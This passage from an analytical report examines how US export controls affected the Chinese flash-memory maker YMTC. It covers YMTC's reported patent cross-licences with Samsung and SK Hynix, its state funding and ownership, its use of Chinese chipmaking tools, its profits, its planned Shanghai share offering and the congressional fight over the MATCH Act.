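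The second reply was about volume. Shilov noted in *China's Blacklisted YMTC Ships World-Leading 232-Layer 3D QLC NAND* that it was unclear whether YMTC could make the chip in substantial quantities. A chipmaker can supply a few consumer drive models even if many chips on each wafer fail, especially if the state covers its losses.

The 2025 chip weakens the first reply. YMTC brought it to market more than two years after the controls began, with a new stack and a new way of connecting the layers. The lower deck had grown from 128 to 150 layers, so unless YMTC made the films thinner, its holes had to be about a sixth deeper. YMTC could therefore still develop more difficult processes. But the point about tools partly holds, because a teardown cannot show whether YMTC drilled those holes with an American machine bought before October 2022 or a newer Chinese one.

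The reply about volume has weakened more, mostly because of YMTC's shipments and product mix rather than teardowns. Li (2026), in *China memory catch-up broadens*, reports that by August 2026 YMTC was making a more advanced mix of layer counts than SK Hynix, which suggests that its best chips were no longer a small part of its output. However, Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, reports that YMTC still lagged in yields and equipment. 凤凰网 puts the yield of the 267-layer chip above 90 per cent but doesn't name a source.

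Defenders of the controls can still argue that YMTC would have advanced faster without them. YMTC was among the first companies to pass 200 layers in 2022, but four years later its volume product had far fewer layers than Samsung's newest. That gap is consistent with a slowdown, but Samsung might have pulled ahead anyway, and YMTC can come close to Samsung's density with fewer layers.

### Samsung and the bonding patents

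Rivals' interest in YMTC's patents is separate evidence of its technical standing. TrendForce's *Samsung Rumored to Adopt Hybrid Bonding Patent from China’s YMTC* (2025) cites a February 2025 report by the Korean outlet ZDNet that Samsung would use a YMTC hybrid bonding patent in its tenth-generation flash, planned at 420 to 430 layers. Mobile World Live cites a Chosun Daily report that the deal was a cross-licence, which lets each company use some of the other's patents.

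Samsung had a technical reason to want a license from YMTC. Its earlier chips had the memory cells on top of the control circuits, and as stacks approach 400 layers, the mechanical stress can damage the circuits underneath. Making the cells and circuits on separate wafers avoids this, but YMTC's patents on joining the wafers are reportedly hard to work around (TrendForce, 2025).

In November 2026 Nikkei Asia cited three people who said Samsung and SK Hynix had both agreed to use parts of Xtacking under cross-licences. None of the companies has confirmed a deal. Radar Digital's *SK Hynix and Samsung license YMTC technology, says Nikkei* (2026) also cites the French consultancy KnowMade, which counted 119 patent documents on hybrid bonding from YMTC, 83 from Samsung and 11 from SK Hynix. The count covers different years for each company and includes applications as well as granted patents.

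If the reports are right, the two largest NAND makers would rather license YMTC's patents than risk infringing them. This is better evidence about YMTC's early research than about how its factories performed after 2022, because YMTC introduced Xtacking in 2018. The licences may be partly a defence against lawsuits, as YMTC has been suing Micron for patent infringement since 2023.

Beijing may now restrict the patent licensing deals. Downing (2026), in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*, reports that a draft Chinese rule would require a government licence to export 3D NAND bonding technology, but not to export chips or drives made with it.

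## State money, Chinese tools and growth to 2026

YMTC was losing a lot of money while it developed the chips that TechInsights and Yole later took apart. Its parent company, CCSH, lost 19.18 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) in 2023, when flash prices hit bottom. The parent's gross margin that year was only 5.45 per cent, according to *长存控股闯关IPO*, an article on its share prospectus in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. YMTC kept building because state investors had just given it a large sum of new capital.

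### The funding rounds

In early 2023 three state-backed investors put 49 billion yuan, about $7 billion, into YMTC. That total includes $1.9 billion from the second phase of the Big Fund. Two investment companies from Hubei province supplied the rest.

That November, the Financial Times reported that YMTC had used up the $7 billion within about a year and had raised billions of dollars more. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed the expense of finding substitutes for American machines and parts. The exact size of the second round is unclear.

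In June 2024, the investment arms of five state banks put about 3.9 billion yuan into the company on condition that it use the money to repay existing debt, according to *长存控股冲刺IPO 一图起底29家发行前股东* (2026), a survey of the shareholders by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. This round therefore lowered the company's borrowings but did not directly pay for tools.

The known sums come to about 53 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion, not counting the late 2023 round, whose size is unspecified. 财经杂志 reports that the group spent 96.4 billion yuan on factories, machines and other long-term assets between the start of 2023 and March 2026, plus 16 billion yuan on research and development. The 2023 injection would have covered about half of the capital spending. It is impossible to tell how much of the total went on replacing American tools, since any flash maker expanding at that rate would have spent heavily.

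The timing of the money probably mattered as much as the amount. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cut NAND investment during the 2022–2023 slump and moved money and factory space to memory for AI processors. A new plant takes two or three years to build, so when AI data centres began buying large amounts of flash, the industry was short of capacity. YMTC had kept investing through the slump and had more chips to sell.

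### Who owns the company

Government investors own nearly all of CCSH, which in turn owns all of YMTC. The prospectus lists these main stakes:

| Shareholder | Type | Stake before the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Hubei Changsheng | Hubei state capital | 26.54% |
| Xinfei Technology | Hubei state capital | 25.35% |
| Big Fund, first phase | Central government fund | 11.97% |
| Big Fund, second phase | Central government fund | 11.38% |
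| Optics Valley Industrial Investment | Hubei state capital | 9.25% |
| Guoxin Fund | Hubei state capital | 5.90% |
| Investment arms of five state banks | State banks | 0.61% each |

These holdings total about 93 per cent, and employees hold a further 1.3 per cent through share plans. The prospectus states that nobody controls the company because no single shareholder has 30 per cent. However, the four Hubei investors in the table together own two-thirds of it.

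### Which tools Chinese suppliers can replace

YMTC has coped with the loss of American tools partly by buying Chinese ones and partly by changing how it makes its chips. Baptista (2026), reporting for Reuters, writes that the company has developed manufacturing techniques that use less advanced machines. Xtacking also helps YMTC add layers with its existing equipment, according to *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (권, 2026), a Korean article that draws on Counterpoint Research.

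Chinese suppliers are strongest in etching and deposition, the steps where YMTC had relied most on Lam Research and Applied Materials. AMEC of Shanghai makes plasma etchers, including machines that etch the deep holes through the stack. Naura of Beijing sells etching and deposition tools, furnaces and cleaning equipment. Piotech of Shenyang specialises in deposition tools, including those that lay down the alternating films, and has developed machines for hybrid bonding.

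AMEC reported in 2025 that chipmakers were using its etcher for holes 60 times as deep as they are wide, and that a 90-to-1 machine was close to market. Each deck of YMTC's 232-layer chip needed holes of about 55 to 1. If layer spacing and hole width stayed the same, the taller deck of the 294-layer chip would need about 65 to 1, slightly more than the first AMEC machine offers. Chinese etchers may therefore be good enough for YMTC's older designs and only now approaching what its newer ones need, but these ratios don't show which machines YMTC uses.

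Lithography remains the clearest gap, because Dutch and Japanese companies still dominate even the older types of scanner that YMTC uses. The inspection and measurement tools that KLA sells are also hard to replace. YMTC's prospectus warns that worsening trade policy could disrupt purchases of key machines and spare parts, which suggests that the company cannot yet equip its lines entirely from China.

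Chinese tools reportedly made up about half of YMTC's equipment by mid-2026. If that figure counts machines, the share by value may be much lower, and an average across old and new lines does not show how much YMTC still buys abroad. Even if 90 per cent of a line's tools are Chinese, the line cannot run if the missing 10 per cent includes its scanners.

### Factories and capacity

The group used 98 per cent of its NAND capacity in the first quarter of 2026, leaving almost no slack at YMTC's two working factories in Wuhan. YMTC can still get more storage out of each wafer by moving to denser chips, but it needs new production lines to process more wafers.

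YMTC is adding a third factory in Wuhan. In September 2025 YMTC and a Hubei state investor set up a company for it with 20.7 billion yuan in registered capital, of which the state investor took almost half. By April 2026 YMTC was planning two more plants after that. The new factories will test Chinese tools more strictly than the existing ones, because YMTC cannot fill them with American machines it bought before October 2022.

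Nearly all of the group's wafer production is in one district of Wuhan, so a power or water failure there could stop most of it.

### Profits, prices and volume

东方财富网's *长存控股IPO迎新进展！* (2026) reports that the group returned to profit in 2024. Its earnings then rose quickly, though its factories contributed little to the speed of the increase.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | Gross margin |
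|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | –19.18 | 5.45% |
| 2025 | 63.19 | 14.21 | 35.3% |
| January–March 2026 | 47.04 | 33.38 | 76.8% |

Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly five times that of a year earlier, and Baptista reports that average NAND prices were 173 per cent above the 2025 average. The revenue comparison is with a single quarter and the price comparison is with a whole year, so dividing one by the other does not give a meaningful figure for volume.

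황 (2026), in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*, puts YMTC's 2025 revenue at 63.19 billion yuan, an average of 15.8 billion a quarter. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.98 times that average, while prices were 2.73 times their 2025 average. Volume was therefore only about 9 per cent above the average 2025 quarter. The estimate is rough because a little of the group's revenue comes from other businesses and the average price also depends on which products YMTC sells.

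The gross margin also rose mainly because of higher prices, rather than a large fall in YMTC's costs. At 2025 prices, the same first-quarter sales would have brought in about 17 billion yuan against production costs of about 11 billion, for a gross margin of 37 per cent, close to the actual margin for 2025.

YMTC did gain on its competitors over a full year. Counterpoint estimates that its share of global NAND revenue rose from 9 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 14 per cent a year later, the largest gain of any major maker. If YMTC's revenue rose nearly fivefold while its share rose by half, the market must have roughly tripled. Most of YMTC's growth therefore came from the expansion of the market, and the rest came from its larger share.

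Even after its record quarter, the group had 3.4 billion yuan of accumulated losses, and it cannot pay cash dividends until it has covered them. Before that quarter the figure would have been about 37 billion. The company also warns in its prospectus that it could fall back into losses if rivals expand too fast. TrendForce expects NAND supply to loosen in the second half of 2027 if consumer demand keeps weakening, though a surge in the use of AI agents could prevent that.

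### Share of storage and share of revenue

YMTC sells a larger share of the world's flash than its revenue ranking suggests. Counterpoint ranked it third by storage shipped in the second quarter of 2026 but fifth by revenue. TrendForce, whose data the prospectus uses, ranked it third on both measures in the first quarter. The companies behind Samsung and SK Hynix are so close that a small change in prices or measurement method can change their order.

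The gap comes mainly from what YMTC sells. Data centre operators pay more for large, fast drives that they have tested at length, but YMTC had almost no server business in 2024. Counterpoint expects servers to provide about 39 per cent of YMTC's revenue by 2028. YMTC also has few large foreign customers, and 财经杂志 says its revenue is heavily concentrated among leading Chinese buyers. Five customers accounted for 54 per cent of sales in the first quarter of 2026.

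Low prices no longer seem to explain YMTC's growth. Its chips were reportedly 20 per cent cheaper than its rivals' when Apple considered them in 2022. By July 2026, according to Reuters sources, YMTC and CXMT were in some cases charging Chinese customers more than the larger Korean makers did.

Counterpoint's estimate of YMTC's shipment share for the second quarter rose from 14 per cent in August to 16.5 per cent in October. Neither 황 nor 권 gives a reason. A difference in how Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, was counted cannot explain the change, because counting it separately would change YMTC's rank but not its share. Counterpoint may have revised a preliminary figure after the prospectus appeared on 21 August. YMTC ranks third with either estimate, though in the August figures it was only narrowly ahead of Kioxia, which also rounded to 14 per cent.

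According to *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026), YMTC wants to be the largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027. That would mean overtaking Samsung, which had 25 per cent of shipments in Counterpoint's August figures. 권 reports a more modest long-term goal of 20 per cent.

### The share offering

CCSH wants to raise 33 billion yuan ($4.9 billion) on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies. It plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan on upgrading production lines and 12.2 billion on research. The price range implies a valuation of 275 billion to 330 billion yuan, so new investors would get 10 to 12 per cent of the company and state owners would keep more than four-fifths.

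The exchange accepted the application on 21 August 2026 and sent its first round of questions by 3 September, only nine working days later. YMTC's parent must pass the exchange's review and then register the offering with the national securities regulator. The application was still pending in mid-October, and the company does not seem to have listed since. Weak investor demand is unlikely to be the obstacle, since CXMT raised up to 66.6 billion yuan when it listed in July.

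### The argument that the listing backfired

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, predicted in January 2023 that China would develop its own machines if it could not buy foreign ones. Chinese state media make a similar argument. The headline of a Global Times article, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), asserts that restrictions only make China stronger. Both have an interest in this conclusion, since ASML sells to China and Beijing wants the controls lifted.

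The mechanism is still plausible. Engineers improve a new etching tool by running thousands of wafers through it in a working factory and finding out why it damages some of them. A chipmaker that can buy a proven Lam machine has little reason to lend its production line to a Chinese supplier and accept the spoiled wafers. After October 2022 YMTC could no longer buy Lam's machines, and state money helped it cover the cost of working with Chinese suppliers. Its large new orders with Naura and other domestic suppliers in April 2023 fit this account.

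But Beijing had been funding Chinese toolmakers long before the listing, and YMTC was already a customer of Naura. The controls at first reduced Naura's sales, if the report of cancelled orders is right. They probably sped up a shift to domestic tools that China was already pursuing, and the October rules, which came first, were at least as responsible for this as the listing. Losing American tools hurt YMTC at once, while the disadvantage to Washington of a stronger Chinese tool industry took years to appear.

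### The argument that the listing leaked

Supporters of tighter controls argue instead that YMTC recovered because the restrictions had gaps. In October 2025 the US House committee on competition with China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. It called for wider restrictions coordinated with allies. The total covers all of China and includes many legal sales of tools for making older chips, so it does not show how much equipment reached YMTC.

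The 2022 listing did not cover foreign machines with little American content, which left room for their sale to YMTC. YMTC acknowledges in its prospectus that it still needs foreign machines and parts, which suggests that some kept arriving. Stockpiled parts and machines bought before the controls could explain part of its production, but this explanation weakens with each year of expansion.

European officials reject the charge. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said the bloc's export controls were effective and there was no leakage, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He may be right about illegal shipments, but the American complaint is largely about sales that allied governments permit.

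Both arguments can be true, because Chinese suppliers gained where they had a usable etcher or deposition tool to offer, and allied suppliers remained important where no usable Chinese tool existed. But the two arguments lead to opposite policies. If the controls mainly helped Naura and AMEC grow, extending them to Dutch and Japanese tools would give Chinese companies the rest of the market. If allied tools kept YMTC going, cutting them off would hurt it most in lithography, where a Chinese replacement is furthest away.

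### The MATCH Act

The second camp's remedy is the MATCH Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in April 2026 to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with those of the United States. The act would apply directly to foreign toolmakers and would threaten YMTC's access to the tools and servicing that the Entity List left companies outside the United States free to supply.

The Netherlands has led the opposition because the bill could harm ASML. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise".

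Supporters of the MATCH Act have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered a move in July to add three export control measures to that bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed such measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The best known would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell AI chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act is probably another. Leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so they could still soften or drop the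 provisions on allied toolmakers.
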